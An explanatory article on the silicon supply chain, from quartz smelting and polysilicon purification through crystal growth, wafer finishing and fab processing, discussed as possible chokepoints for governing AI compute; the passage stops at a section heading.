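# The silicon supply chain, from quartz to the chips that train large language models

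## What the silicon supply chain is and how it reaches AI

The silicon supply chain is the series of industries that turn quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, into the processors used to train and run AI. Firms mine quartz, extract silicon from it in furnaces, purify the silicon, grow it into crystals, slice the crystals into wafers, print circuits on the wafers and join the finished circuits to memory. The processors then go into data centres. Hardly any firm works at more than a few of these stages, and at several of them a handful of companies or places account for most of the production. Governments and researchers therefore treat the chain as a possible way to govern AI.

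### From semiconductor to accelerator

A semiconductor conducts electricity better than glass but worse than copper, and manufacturers can adjust its conductivity. Pure silicon conducts poorly. According to *What is silicon?* by Elkem, a silicon producer, adding impurities makes it possible to control how current moves through the material. Doping is the deliberate addition of these impurities in small, measured amounts. It lets manufacturers give neighbouring regions of one piece of silicon different electrical behaviour.

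A transistor is a switch built from such regions. Intel's *The Transistor's Pre-History* describes the type used in modern chips. Current enters at a source, crosses a channel, and leaves at a drain. An electrode called the gate sits on top of the channel. When the gate is off, no current crosses. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, which lets current flow. The transistor has no moving parts to wear out, and *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* notes that it switches in a fraction of a nanosecond.

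Chipmakers build transistors in two complementary types, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. One of each makes a NOT gate, the simplest logic circuit, whose output is always the opposite of its input. The "low" type sits between the power supply and an output wire, the "high" type sits between that output and ground, and the gates of both transistors receive the same input. A high input connects the output to ground, and a low input connects it to the supply. AND and OR gates need a few more transistors. Intel says a simple adding circuit needs fewer than 30, and a processor has billions.

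Manufacturers make these circuits on wafers, thin polished discs of single-crystal silicon that measure 300 mm across for advanced chips. A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of one circuit on each wafer, and a saw then cuts them apart into individual dies. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work. "Chip" can mean either a bare die or a die in its protective package. An accelerator is a packaged chip built for the arithmetic of AI, and it usually holds more than silicon logic. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists processor dies, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, and the advanced packaging that joins the two on a shared base. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators.

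### Why training takes so many of them

Compute means computing power. For a training run, it is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that predicts the next fragment of a text (a token). Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the prediction error. Engineers' usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. To illustrate with round numbers, a model with a trillion parameters, all active on each token, and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 7,900 years to do this, while 30,000 of them sharing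 the work without loss would take a little over three months. Memory is also a limit, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each fill two terabytes, several times what one accelerator holds. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The chain, stage by stage

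| Stage | Main inputs | Output | Type of firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Quartz or quartzite rock | Sized lumps of silica (silicon dioxide) | Mining companies |
| Metallurgical-grade silicon | Lump quartz, carbon, electricity | Silicon of about 98 to 99% purity | Silicon smelters |
| Polysilicon | Metallurgical-grade silicon, process gases | Silicon of at least 11N purity, in chunks | Specialist chemical companies |
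| Crystal and wafer | Polysilicon, doping elements, crucibles of high-purity quartz | Polished single-crystal wafers | Wafer makers |
| Fabrication | Wafers, a chip design, gases and chemicals, production machines | Wafers covered with finished dies | Foundries, and chipmakers with their own fabs |
| Memory and packaging | Processor dies, memory dies, a shared base | Processor and HBM joined in one package | Memory makers, foundries, packaging companies |
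| Accelerator | Packaged devices, circuit boards, test equipment | Tested accelerators ready for servers | Chip designers and their contractors |
| Training cluster | Accelerators, servers, networking, cooling, electricity | Compute | Cloud companies and AI developers |

"11N" means eleven nines of purity, or 99.999999999%, which is about one part of impurity in a hundred billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, gives that level as the minimum for chips in comments to the US Commerce Department. Solar panels can use less pure polysilicon, and the solar industry takes most of the world's supply. Chips are an even smaller part of the market for silicon metal, which is further upstream. Schnebele (2026), in the US Geological Survey's *Silicon*, reports that the main American buyers of silicon metal are makers of aluminium alloys and chemical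 companies. The USGS's *Silicon Statistics and Information* reports that only small quantities go on to semiconductors. If a government restricted metallurgical-grade silicon to slow AI, it would affect car-part foundries and sealant makers long before data centres.

A table also makes the chain look more linear than it is. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a network in which separate industries feed the same product, and cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. HBM makers, for example, process their own wafers in their own fabs, so the first half of the chain happens twice, once for the memory and once for the processor, before the two are combined in the package.

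### Designers, foundries and equipment makers

News reports often use "chipmaker" for three different kinds of company. A chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs the circuit using specialised software and sells the finished product. Most designers don't own a fab. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, mainly for their own data centres. A foundry runs fabs to make other firms' designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading one. Intel and Samsung are the third kind, because each designs and makes its own chips and also offers to make other companies' designs.

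Equipment makers sell the machines inside the fab. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the finest layers. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA supply other tools, including ones that deposit material, etch it away or inspect the result. Marciniak stresses that these suppliers complement each other, so a fab that lacks any essential class of machine cannot produce chips. A fab also needs the suppliers' spare parts and service engineers for as long as it runs.

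Governments gain a different power from controlling each kind of firm. Rules for a designer can determine who buys its accelerators, rules for a foundry can determine whose designs are made into chips, and rules for an equipment maker affect which firms can become advanced foundries years later.

Foundries sell their processes by "node", with names such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once referred to the size of features on the chip. It no longer measures any part of the transistor, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

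### The trouble with "sand"

According to Elkem, silicon producers use lumps of quartz or quartzite, typically 5 to 100 mm across, and cannot use fine sand. Popular accounts and industry sources nevertheless say that chips start as sand, and the Semiconductor Industry Association traces the wafer back to "common sand". Most sand is largely silica, but it would clog the furnace. The furnace gives off large volumes of carbon monoxide and silicon monoxide gas, and the silicon monoxide must spread evenly through the solid material above for the operator to recover its silicon. Lumps leave gaps for the gas, and operators often add wood chips to open up more.

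A second kind of quartz enters the chain later, when wafer makers melt polysilicon in crucibles of fused quartz. The crucibles require high-purity quartz because an ordinary grade would contaminate the melt. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, another US Geological Survey summary, defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and some products contain less than 10. Around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, two companies obtain it from pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock that also yields feldspar and mica. They crush, wash and sort the material, then apply further physical, chemical and thermal treatment. The chip's silicon comes from the furnace quartz rather than from this crucible quartz. Ground high-purity quartz looks like sand, and the American tariff schedule lists it under a heading for sand, which has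 probably added to the confusion.

The two materials also differ in how easily a buyer could replace a supplier. Schnebele describes the world's resources for making silicon as abundant, with enough in most producing countries to last many decades. Goodin describes high-purity quartz as limited to a few locations and finds no economic substitute for most of its uses; synthetic quartz would work but costs too much for common use. The effects of a quartz shortage could therefore range from minimal to serious, depending on the type of quartz.

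### What makes a stage a chokepoint

A stage is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers, its customers have no ready substitute and hold little stock, and a replacement would take a long time to build. A high market share meets only the first of these conditions. For example, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* reports that the United States has a strong position in design software and in the reusable circuit designs that chip designers license, yet China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries hold meaningful shares of the market for designing logic chips. Software and licences are also easier to transfer than machines.

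*Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* has a similar list, but it replaces stock with the product's importance to downstream industries. That condition distinguishes chips from bananas, which the United States also imports but could lose without crippling any industry. It does little to distinguish the stages of the silicon chain, because an accelerator needs every one of them. Stock is more useful for comparing the stages, because buyers can store some materials for years, which gives them time if supply stops, but they can't store a specialist engineer's maintenance visits.

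The last two tests together give an estimate of how long a shortage would last. Suppose supply stops for *D* months, customers hold *S* months of stock, and a substitute or new supplier would take *R* months to arrive. Customers then go short for the smaller of *D* and *R*, minus *S*, or not at all if the result is negative. If a factory closes for two months and customers hold three months of stock, they lose no production. If a supplier permanently refuses to sell and a replacement takes five years to build, the same stock leaves them short for 57 months. Real customers would ration their stock, so these figures are rough, but they show how two kinds of disruption differ. An accident usually ends before anyone can build a replacement, so the shortage depends mostly on stocks, whereas an embargo may have no end date, in which case it depends mainly on the replacement time.

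An input's price is a poor guide to its importance in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint on the inputs to AI, uses a standard result: when the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a chemical makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds only about 0.1%, which the buyer will readily pay. But without the chemical, the chip can't be made. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing supply, even of very cheap inputs. Purity rules make a lost supplier harder to replace, because a new one may face a lengthy qualification, in which the customer tests the material in its own process before relying on it.

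### The claim under test

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that controlling compute is an especially effective way to govern AI, partly because so few firms dominate key steps in making advanced chips. The claim tested here is that this concentration makes AI governable because a government with authority over those firms could find out who is building the most powerful systems and influence who can build them.

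Several kinds of evidence help show how much leverage comes from controlling a stage of the supply chain. Process engineering explains why a stage is hard to do without or to copy, and production figures show how many suppliers it has. Accidental interruptions show how long customers can keep operating on their stocks. Export controls are the closest thing to a direct test, because governments have already tried to use this leverage on an unwilling buyer. Attempts to replicate stages elsewhere indicate how long the leverage lasts.

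## From quartz to polished wafer

Silicon leaves the furnace containing roughly 1% impurities. Producers purify it chemically into chip-grade polysilicon, which contains about a billionth of that amount. Wafer makers buy the polysilicon and grow it into single crystals, which removes most of the remaining metal but also dissolves a little of the crucible into the silicon. How hard a step is to copy depends largely on how pure its product has to be.

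### Extracting silicon in an arc furnace

Quartz is silicon bound to oxygen, and the bond is so strong that producers need both intense heat and another element to carry the oxygen away. They use carbon, in the form of coal, coke, charcoal and wood chips. The overall reaction, carbothermic reduction, is:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

An electric arc supplies the heat. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the large furnaces are steel pots more than ten metres across, with three carbon electrodes, each about a metre and a half thick. They run day and night, and most rotate slowly, about one turn a month, which helps break up crusts in the material.

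*Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024) describes how the carbon removes oxygen from the quartz indirectly, through a series of reactions. Deep in the furnace, at up to 2,000 °C, quartz reacts with silicon carbide and gives off silicon monoxide gas (2SiO₂ + SiC → 3SiO + CO). Some of this gas reacts with more silicon carbide to form liquid silicon (SiO + SiC → 2Si + CO). The rest rises to a cooler zone and reacts with fresh carbon to form the silicon carbide used in the hot zone (SiO + 2C → SiC + CO). The furnace needs lumps rather than sand so that the gas can rise through the gaps between them.

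According to NTNU, a 35-megawatt furnace takes in about 7.5 tonnes of quartz and 2.8 tonnes of reactive carbon an hour and produces just over 3 tonnes of silicon. The quartz contains 3.5 tonnes of silicon, so nearly nine-tenths of the silicon comes out as metal. Most of the rest escapes as silicon monoxide, which burns in the air to a fine silica dust that goes to cement makers.

The product, metallurgical-grade silicon, is 98 to 99% pure. Iron and aluminium are typical contaminants, along with traces of boron and phosphorus. This is pure enough for aluminium foundries but not for wafer makers.

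### Purifying silicon as a liquid

Washing a lump of silicon in acid cleans only the surface, because the acid can't reach iron atoms inside the solid. Producers have nevertheless tried to purify the metal directly. *Polysilicon Production Processes*, by the market research firm Bernreuter Research, describes how they melted it under vacuum, blew reactive gases through it, treated it with slag, or crushed it and leached it with acid. These methods use much less energy than the chemical route and eventually reached 6N purity, but 6N silicon contains 100,000 times as many foreign atoms as 11N. The last commercial manufacturer using them stopped production in 2020.

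Nearly all producers use the Siemens process instead, which Siemens and Wacker, two German companies, developed in the 1950s. They turn the silicon into a liquid compound, purify the liquid, and then turn it back into silicon. They begin by grinding metallurgical-grade silicon to a powder and reacting it with hydrogen chloride gas at about 300 °C:

Si + 3HCl → HSiCl₃ + H₂

The product is trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at only 31.8 °C. The impurities also react with the hydrogen chloride, so iron, aluminium and boron become chlorides. Elements that were mixed in one solid are now in separate compounds with different boiling points, which distillation can separate. When trichlorosilane evaporates, the iron and aluminium chlorides stay behind as solids. Compounds with boiling points closer to that of trichlorosilane, such as dichlorosilane (8.1 °C) and silicon tetrachloride (56.8 °C),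 have to be separated in tall columns where the vapour repeatedly condenses and evaporates.

Distillation reaches every molecule of a liquid, and producers can repeat it. If one pass removed 99% of a contaminant, five passes would leave one part in ten billion of the original amount. In *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon*, Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold (2025) report that chip material typically goes through five distillation cycles and solar material through three.

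To recover the silicon, producers mix the purified vapour with hydrogen and pass it over thin silicon rods, which an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C:

HSiCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

The silicon settles on rods that are also made of silicon, so it need not touch a foreign surface that might contaminate it. The handbook chapter *Single-Crystal Silicon* lists this as one of the reasons for choosing trichlorosilane. The rods are so pure that they barely conduct when cold, so operators preheat them to about 400 °C before the current can heat them further. After 200 to 300 hours the rods are 150 to 200 mm thick. Workers then shut down the reactor, break the rods into chunks and etch the chunks in acid to remove surface metal.

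About 30% of the silicon that enters the reactor ends up on the rods, according to the same chapter. Much of the rest leaves as silicon tetrachloride, which most plants convert back into trichlorosilane.

| Step | Temperature | Electricity per kg of silicon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | Up to 2,000 °C | 11–13 kWh | Silicon of 98–99% purity |
| Making trichlorosilane | About 300 °C | About 9 kWh | A mixture of chlorides |
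| Distillation | 30–60 °C | No extra, because it runs on waste heat | Purified trichlorosilane |
| Deposition on rods | About 1,100 °C | About 66 kWh | Polysilicon of 10N to 11N |
| Acid etching | Room temperature | About 1 kWh | Chunks with clean surfaces |

The furnace figure comes from Hoover and colleagues, and the other electricity figures come from Brailovsky and colleagues, who add about 16 kWh for gas recovery, hydrogen and general plant services. This brings their total for purification to 92 kWh per kilogram, seven or eight times what the furnace uses. They treat 92 kWh as the low end of a range that runs to 124 kWh. The high end is rough because it is based on the electricity bills of whole companies and assumes that polysilicon accounts for 90% of them. Wacker, one of those companies, commissioned the study.

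Solar polysilicon needs only 60 to 71 kWh per kilogram, less than chip-grade polysilicon, mostly because it can be deposited faster. Chip customers want smooth, uniform rods, which grow at about 1 mm an hour, while solar rods can grow at 1.9 mm an hour. A reactor making chip material therefore has to stay hot for longer to produce each kilogram.

The main alternative is the fluidised-bed reactor. Gas blown in from the bottom holds up tiny silicon seeds, and silicon from the gas collects on them until they are heavy enough to drop out as granules. With monosilane (SiH₄) as the gas, this works at 650 to 700 °C. Bernreuter Research estimates that heating takes a tenth of the electricity a rod reactor uses, and the granules can be collected without stopping the reactor. However, the granules can pick up contamination from the reactor wall, which therefore needs a costly liner, and some of the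 silicon comes out as useless dust. *Single-Crystal Silicon* judged the granules as good as conventional polysilicon and expected them to transform crystal growing. That has happened only in part. Brailovsky and colleagues report that the granules' share of solar-grade polysilicon rose from 2% to 15% between 2020 and 2024, but they still describe the Siemens process as the main industrial route for chips.

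### What eleven nines leaves in the silicon

A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At 11N purity, one atom in 10¹¹ is foreign, so each cubic centimetre still contains about 500 billion foreign atoms.

That number is small compared with what manufacturers add on purpose. Kiel University's teaching notes *Segregation and Striations in CZ Silicon* give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ doping atoms per cubic centimetre of crystal. Even the lightest doping is about 200 times the 11N allowance. If the starting material had about as many impurity atoms as doping atoms, the manufacturer could not control how the silicon conducts.

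The "11N" figure doesn't include every element, though. Brailovsky and colleagues reproduce the limits in China's national standard for chip polysilicon. The standard's top grade allows up to 5 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre of boron and aluminium combined, and 1.5 × 10¹² of phosphorus, arsenic and antimony combined, all of which change how silicon conducts. The limit for carbon is 10¹⁵. Silicon with that much carbon is 99.999998% pure, or seven nines. A producer can therefore advertise such silicon as 11N only by leaving out carbon, so a buyer has to check the limit for each element rather than rely on the number of nines.

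### Growing a single crystal

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals that point in different directions, and the boundaries between them would disrupt the circuits. So wafer makers melt the polysilicon and let it freeze as one crystal, nearly always by the Czochralski method.

Crystal growers load the chunks into a crucible of fused quartz and heat it to a little over 1,400 °C in a stream of argon. A machine lowers a small seed crystal until it touches the melt, then slowly raises it. Silicon freezes onto the bottom of the seed and continues its pattern of atoms. The sudden heat of contact causes dislocations, which are faults in the rows of atoms, so the growers begin with a neck only a few millimetres thick, where these faults disappear. They then pull more slowly, which widens the crystal into a cone and finally to its full diameter.

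The crystal turns about 15 times a minute and the crucible about 5 times, usually in the opposite direction, which evens out differences in temperature. As the melt runs down, the machine raises the crucible to keep the freezing surface at a fixed height, as *Inverse response behaviour in the bright ring radius measurement* (2021) describes. An optical sensor measures the crystal's diameter, and the controls correct the pulling speed. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a typical crystal for 300 mm wafers is 7 feet (about 2.1 metres) long and weighs 600 pounds (about 270 kg).

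All this time, the molten silicon slowly dissolves the crucible. Much of the oxygen from the quartz leaves the melt as silicon monoxide, which the argon carries off, but some enters the crystal. Kiel University's example of a customer specification is 6.5 × 10¹⁷ oxygen atoms per cubic centimetre, give or take 10%. That is over a million times the total number of foreign atoms allowed in 11N silicon. If oxygen counted as an impurity, the finished crystal would be only about 99.999% silicon.

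Customers accept oxygen in the right amount. As the crystal cools, the oxygen gathers into specks of silicon dioxide, and growers aim for many tiny, harmless specks rather than a few large ones that would ruin chips. They control the oxygen partly by adjusting the rotation. They also use magnets, because molten silicon conducts electricity and a magnetic field can slow its flow.

### How freezing purifies the crystal

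Most elements fit poorly into solid silicon, so they mostly stay in the liquid as the melt freezes. The segregation coefficient, *k*, is an element's concentration in the newly frozen solid divided by its concentration in the melt. An element with a *k* of 1 would enter the crystal as readily as silicon does.

Suppose the melt starts with an impurity concentration *C*₀, and a fraction *f* of it has frozen. Call the concentration in the remaining melt *M*. The next sliver to freeze removes only *k* times its proportional share of the impurity, so if *k* is below 1 the melt becomes more concentrated:

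d*M*/d*f* = (1 − *k*)*M*/(1 − *f*)

The solution is *M* = *C*₀(1 − *f*)ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying by *k* gives the concentration in the solid at that point, which is the Scheil equation:

*C* = *k*·*C*₀·(1 − *f*)ᵏ⁻¹

The equation assumes that the melt stays well mixed, that atoms don't move once they have frozen, and that nothing enters the melt as it freezes. Oxygen doesn't follow the equation because the crucible keeps adding more of it to the melt.

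Boron has a *k* of about 0.8, and the usual figure for iron is about 10⁻⁵. The table gives each element's concentration in the crystal as a multiple of its starting concentration in the melt.

| Share of the melt frozen | Boron (*k* = 0.8) | Iron (*k* = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (first crystal) | 0.80 | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.00002 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.00005 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 0.0001 |

When 90% of the melt has frozen, only about one iron atom in 43,000 has entered the crystal, but boron has hardly separated from the silicon.

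Real crystals end up somewhat less pure than this, because rejected atoms collect just in front of the freezing surface before they can mix back into the melt. Researchers therefore measure an "effective" *k*, which depends on how the crystal grew. *Segregation of impurities in directionally solidified silicon*, from Exxon's research company, reports 0.803 for boron and about 10⁻⁴ for iron, ten times the usual value for iron. Those ingots froze inside their containers, so they may not match pulled crystals exactly. *Boron segregation control in silicon crystal ingots grown in Czochralski process* (Sim, Lee and Kim, 2006) reports 0.751 for boron in pulled crystals 207 mm across. Even with the higher figure for iron, only about one iron atom in 4,300 would enter the first 90% of the crystal.

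In *Impurities in Silicon Solar Cells*, Hopkins and his team at Westinghouse tested the principle on many elements. They added known amounts of metals to melts, used the segregation coefficients to predict the concentrations in the crystals, and then measured the actual concentrations. The predictions matched the measurements closely, although the crystals were only 3.5 cm across.

Crystal growth can remove iron left over from earlier purification but almost no boron, so polysilicon producers have to remove the boron beforehand by distillation.

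A high *k* is an advantage for doping because an element that enters the crystal readily spreads more evenly along it. Kiel University gives this as one reason why growers use boron, phosphorus and arsenic and almost never gallium or aluminium. Even boron, with a *k* of 0.8, becomes more concentrated as the crystal grows. If a customer allows doping to vary by 5% either way, the crystal will leave that range after about 40% of the melt has frozen, unless the grower corrects for it. The last of the melt holds most of the metal impurities, and wafer makers discard it as "pot scrap".

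### The crucible

Even a crucible made of high-purity quartz is far less pure than the silicon it holds. It is usable because only a thin layer dissolves into the silicon, but the margin for contamination is small.

The oxygen in the crystal gives only a lower limit for how much quartz dissolves, because much of the oxygen escapes as gas. At Kiel University's example concentration, a 270 kg crystal holds about 2 grams of oxygen, the amount in nearly 4 grams of quartz. At 10 parts per million of impurities, a level that only the best grades beat, that quartz would release about 40 micrograms of foreign material, more than ten times the 11N limit for a crystal of that size. Quartz with 1,000 parts per million would release a hundred times as much. Segregation keeps most of the metals out of the crystal but little of any boron.

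*Impurity Incorporation in Czochralski Silicon Grown for VLSI* (1983) provides direct evidence of this. It reports that crucibles from outside suppliers contained up to 100 parts per million of aluminium and 1 part per million of boron. These impurities altered the crystals' doping enough to change the dopant's apparent segregation coefficient.

Quartz producers have no cheap equivalent of the trichlorosilane used to purify silicon. According to *Naturally occurring 32Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors* (2017), purifying silica chemically is difficult and costly, so crucible makers start with the purest ores they can get, such as those from Spruce Pine, and clean them by flotation and acid washing. *Single-Crystal Silicon* mentions that high-purity quartz can also be made from the silicon tetrachloride left over from the Siemens process. A long enough shortage of natural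 quartz could make this synthetic quartz worth its price.

A crucible also wears out. The glass softens and sags at these temperatures. The wall has two layers. According to *Fused Quartz Crucibles for PV Applications* (Di Sabatino, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the outer layer contains gas bubbles that give it strength and better thermal properties, while the inner layer should have almost none. The bubbles grow during use. If they reach the inner surface, they can release particles into the melt, which may stop the silicon from growing as a single crystal (*Investigation of gas bubble growth in fused silica crucibles*, 2020).

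The glass also changes structure. Liu and Carlberg's *Reactions between Liquid Silicon and Vitreous Silica* (1992) found that where liquid silicon touches the crucible, the glass dissolves and cristobalite, a crystalline form of silica, grows in its place. An even layer of cristobalite stiffens the wall, but the change can also lead to defects in the silicon. Warden and colleagues' *Cristobalite Formation in Fused Quartz Crucibles* (2024) describes cristobalite formation as inevitable during crystal growth, and crucible makers use barium to control it.

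Besides keeping the melt clean, purer quartz may make a crucible last longer. Di Sabatino and colleagues compared three types of solar crucible before and after each had produced one crystal in an industrial machine. Bubbles grew most in the type made from standard sand and least in the one made from fine, high-purity sand. The test can't separate the effects of purity and grain size, because the only crucible with high purity and coarse grains spent much less time in the furnace and so had less time to form bubbles.

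Solar companies often grow several crystals from one crucible, but Stewart, writing for the American Ceramic Society, describes the crucibles used for chip silicon as single-use. A wafer maker therefore needs a steady supply of crucibles, while it can keep a furnace or crystal puller for years.

Growers can avoid crucibles with the float-zone method. A coil moves along a polysilicon rod, melting a narrow band, and the silicon behind the band freezes as a single crystal. Because no quartz dissolves into the melt, the crystal contains very little oxygen, which suits power electronics. But *Single-Crystal Silicon* treats diameters of 150 to 200 mm as large for this method, while advanced chips need 300 mm wafers. It also estimates that the Czochralski method, which uses crucibles, accounts for about 95% of single-crystal silicon, so float-zone machines could not soon make up for a loss of crucibles.

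### Slicing, polishing and epitaxy

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, wafer makers then grind the crystal into an even cylinder, find the direction of its atomic rows with X-rays and cut a notch along its side to mark that direction. They cut off the ends, divide the cylinder into segments, check the alignment again and slice the segments into wafers with diamond saws.

A freshly cut wafer is grey and rough, with a sharp edge that breaks easily. The maker first grinds a bevel on the edge, then grinds or laps both faces to flatten them and remove saw damage. A laser marks each wafer with a code, so a chipmaker can trace any die back to the machines that shaped its wafer. Etching with acid or another chemical removes stressed material, and polishing gives both faces a mirror finish. The front gets one more polish because the circuits will go there. The maker then cleans each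 wafer, takes thousands of measurements of it, and shares them with the customer.

Many memory chips are built directly on polished wafers. Wafers for logic chips, including AI processors, usually go through epitaxy first. The wafer maker passes a silicon-bearing gas, mainly trichlorosilane, over the hot wafer to grow a thin layer of new crystal, often with different doping. Because the silicon in this layer comes from distilled gas and has never been in a crucible, it gives the chipmaker a cleaner surface. The wafer underneath must still be a good crystal, because the new layer follows its structure.

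### Qualification and the delay for new suppliers

The arc furnace would be the easiest step for a company entering this part of the chain, because its product can contain 1% impurities and has many buyers outside the chip industry. Chip-grade polysilicon is much harder to make. A producer has to keep boron and phosphorus to around one atom in a hundred billion in every batch, and no later step will remove excess boron.

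Crystal growth is difficult because temperature, pulling speed, rotation, argon flow and magnetic field all affect each other, so adjusting one to correct the oxygen level can upset the doping or the diameter. Stewart describes growers who learn as apprentices to experienced growers. Kiel University describes a process so automated that the operator may not touch the controls once it has started, with settings from models that companies rarely discuss in public. In both accounts, the knowledge stays inside a few firms, so a newcomer can buy the machine and still not know how to run the process.

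Customers add further delay. A wafer maker can't start growing a crystal until the chipmaker specifies the diameter, crystal direction, resistivity and levels of oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. The chipmaker tunes its cleaning and printing steps to details as small as the shape of the wafer's edge. A wafer from another supplier might pass every measurement and still lower the yield, and the chipmaker would find out only by running it through the fab.

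Wolfgang Storm, a marketing specialist at Wacker, says in the company's *Purity Is Our Recipe for Success* that qualifying a new supplier of the purest polysilicon "takes years". He gives no exact figure, and Wacker benefits if investors believe him. Schnebele reports an American case that suggests the barrier is real. One US plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon, after failing to meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume. However, her polysilicon category also includes solar material, which has less demanding requirements.

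A new polysilicon producer has to satisfy a wafer maker, whose customers may then want to test wafers made from the new material. Neither the wafer maker nor its customers can begin full trials until the plant is producing, so any estimate of how long a replacement would take has to include the time for construction and then for qualification.

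## Building transistors: layers, etching, doping and wiring

A wafer arrives at the fab as a blank disc of crystal. Over the next three or four months, the chipmaker builds transistors into its surface and stacks wiring above them, one patterned layer at a time. Textbooks describe every kind of step, but the hard part is getting about two thousand steps to work together.

### One layer, repeated a hundred times

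One of the early layers consists of trenches filled with silicon oxide, which stop charge from leaking between neighbouring transistors. To make it, a machine first deposits a hard film over the whole wafer. Another machine drips photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the middle of the wafer, spins the wafer to spread the liquid evenly and bakes it, as Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Production 101* describes. A lithography machine then projects the pattern onto the resist. Chipmakers mostly use positive resist, which dissolves more easily where light has hit it, according to ASML's guide *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). A developer washes away the exposed resist, leaving openings in the shape of the trenches.

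An etching machine cuts through the film and then into the silicon wherever the resist has openings. An oxygen plasma burns off the remaining resist. The fab then cleans the wafer, fills the trenches with oxide, polishes away the excess and measures the result before starting the next layer. In doping layers, the resist shields parts of the wafer from a beam of ions, and there may be nothing to etch.

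Kiel University's *Process Integration* says the most primitive transistor takes five passes through this cycle and about 100 steps. ASML's *How microchips are made* says a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and Applied Materials' *SEMICON West 2025 Technology Breakfast* (2025) counts more than 2,000 steps for a chip with the newest type of transistor. Both the primitive transistor and the modern chip take about 20 steps per layer, so most of the growth in steps comes from extra layers. The total depends on what counts as a step, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* mentions about 5,000.

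A fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, so 100 layers would take 14 to 21 weeks. Manufacturers report similar times. Li gives more than three months, and Rapidus, a Japanese foundry start-up, says a 2 nm wafer typically takes 120 days, or 17 weeks (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Chips from the older 28 nm generation have 40 to 50 layers and take roughly 40 days, according to ECIA, an electronics trade association.

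Wafers spend part of this time waiting, because a lithography machine prints the 25 wafers in a batch one by one. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step and promises to finish them in 50 days, but it doesn't expect mass production until 2027.

### Etching straight down

Acid cuts sideways about as fast as it cuts down. If a fab used it to cut 50 nm deep through an opening 20 nm wide, the acid would also remove about 50 nm of material under each edge. The cavity would be about 120 nm wide at the top and would merge with neighbouring cavities.

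Fabs therefore cut fine features with plasma, a gas in which an electric field has stripped electrons from some of the atoms and molecules. Reactive fragments in the plasma, such as fluorine or chlorine atoms, drift in every direction and settle on all exposed surfaces. The positive ions accelerate straight down because the field just above the wafer is vertical. They strike the floor of the trench and hardly touch its walls, and the fragments react with silicon much faster where ions strike. The reaction turns the silicon into a gas, such as silicon tetrafluoride, which pumps remove. Many recipes also include a gas that coats the walls with a protective film.

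Even plasma etches vertical walls only when it is carefully adjusted. Applied Materials' *Logic Master Class* (2026) describes how conventional etchers leave V-shaped cavities. The newest transistors have three stacked channels, so a tapered cavity would give each channel a different length and make them switch differently. Engineers square off the cavity by adjusting the energy and angle of the ions.

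### Depositing and polishing

Many films form when gases react on the hot wafer, or when a machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they settle on the wafer. Both methods tend to coat the mouth of a narrow gap faster than its floor, and can seal the gap before it is full.

Atomic layer deposition avoids this by feeding in two gases in turn. The first sticks to the surface in a single layer until it has nowhere left to attach. Pumps clear the excess. The second gas reacts with that layer to form the film and leaves a surface the first can stick to again. Each round adds about a tenth of a nanometre wherever the gases can reach, including the undersides of overhanging parts. Operators set the thickness by counting rounds, so a 2 nm film takes about 20. The process is slow, and fabs use it mainly where a difference of a few atoms in thickness matters.

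Building up layers leaves an uneven surface, which would put parts of the next pattern out of focus. In chemical-mechanical polishing, a machine presses the wafer face down against a rotating pad wetted with slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive grains. Chemicals in the slurry soften the surface and the grains rub it away. High spots bear more of the pressure, so they wear down faster. Slurries also remove some materials faster than others, which helps operators stop at the layer underneath.

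### How doping makes a switch

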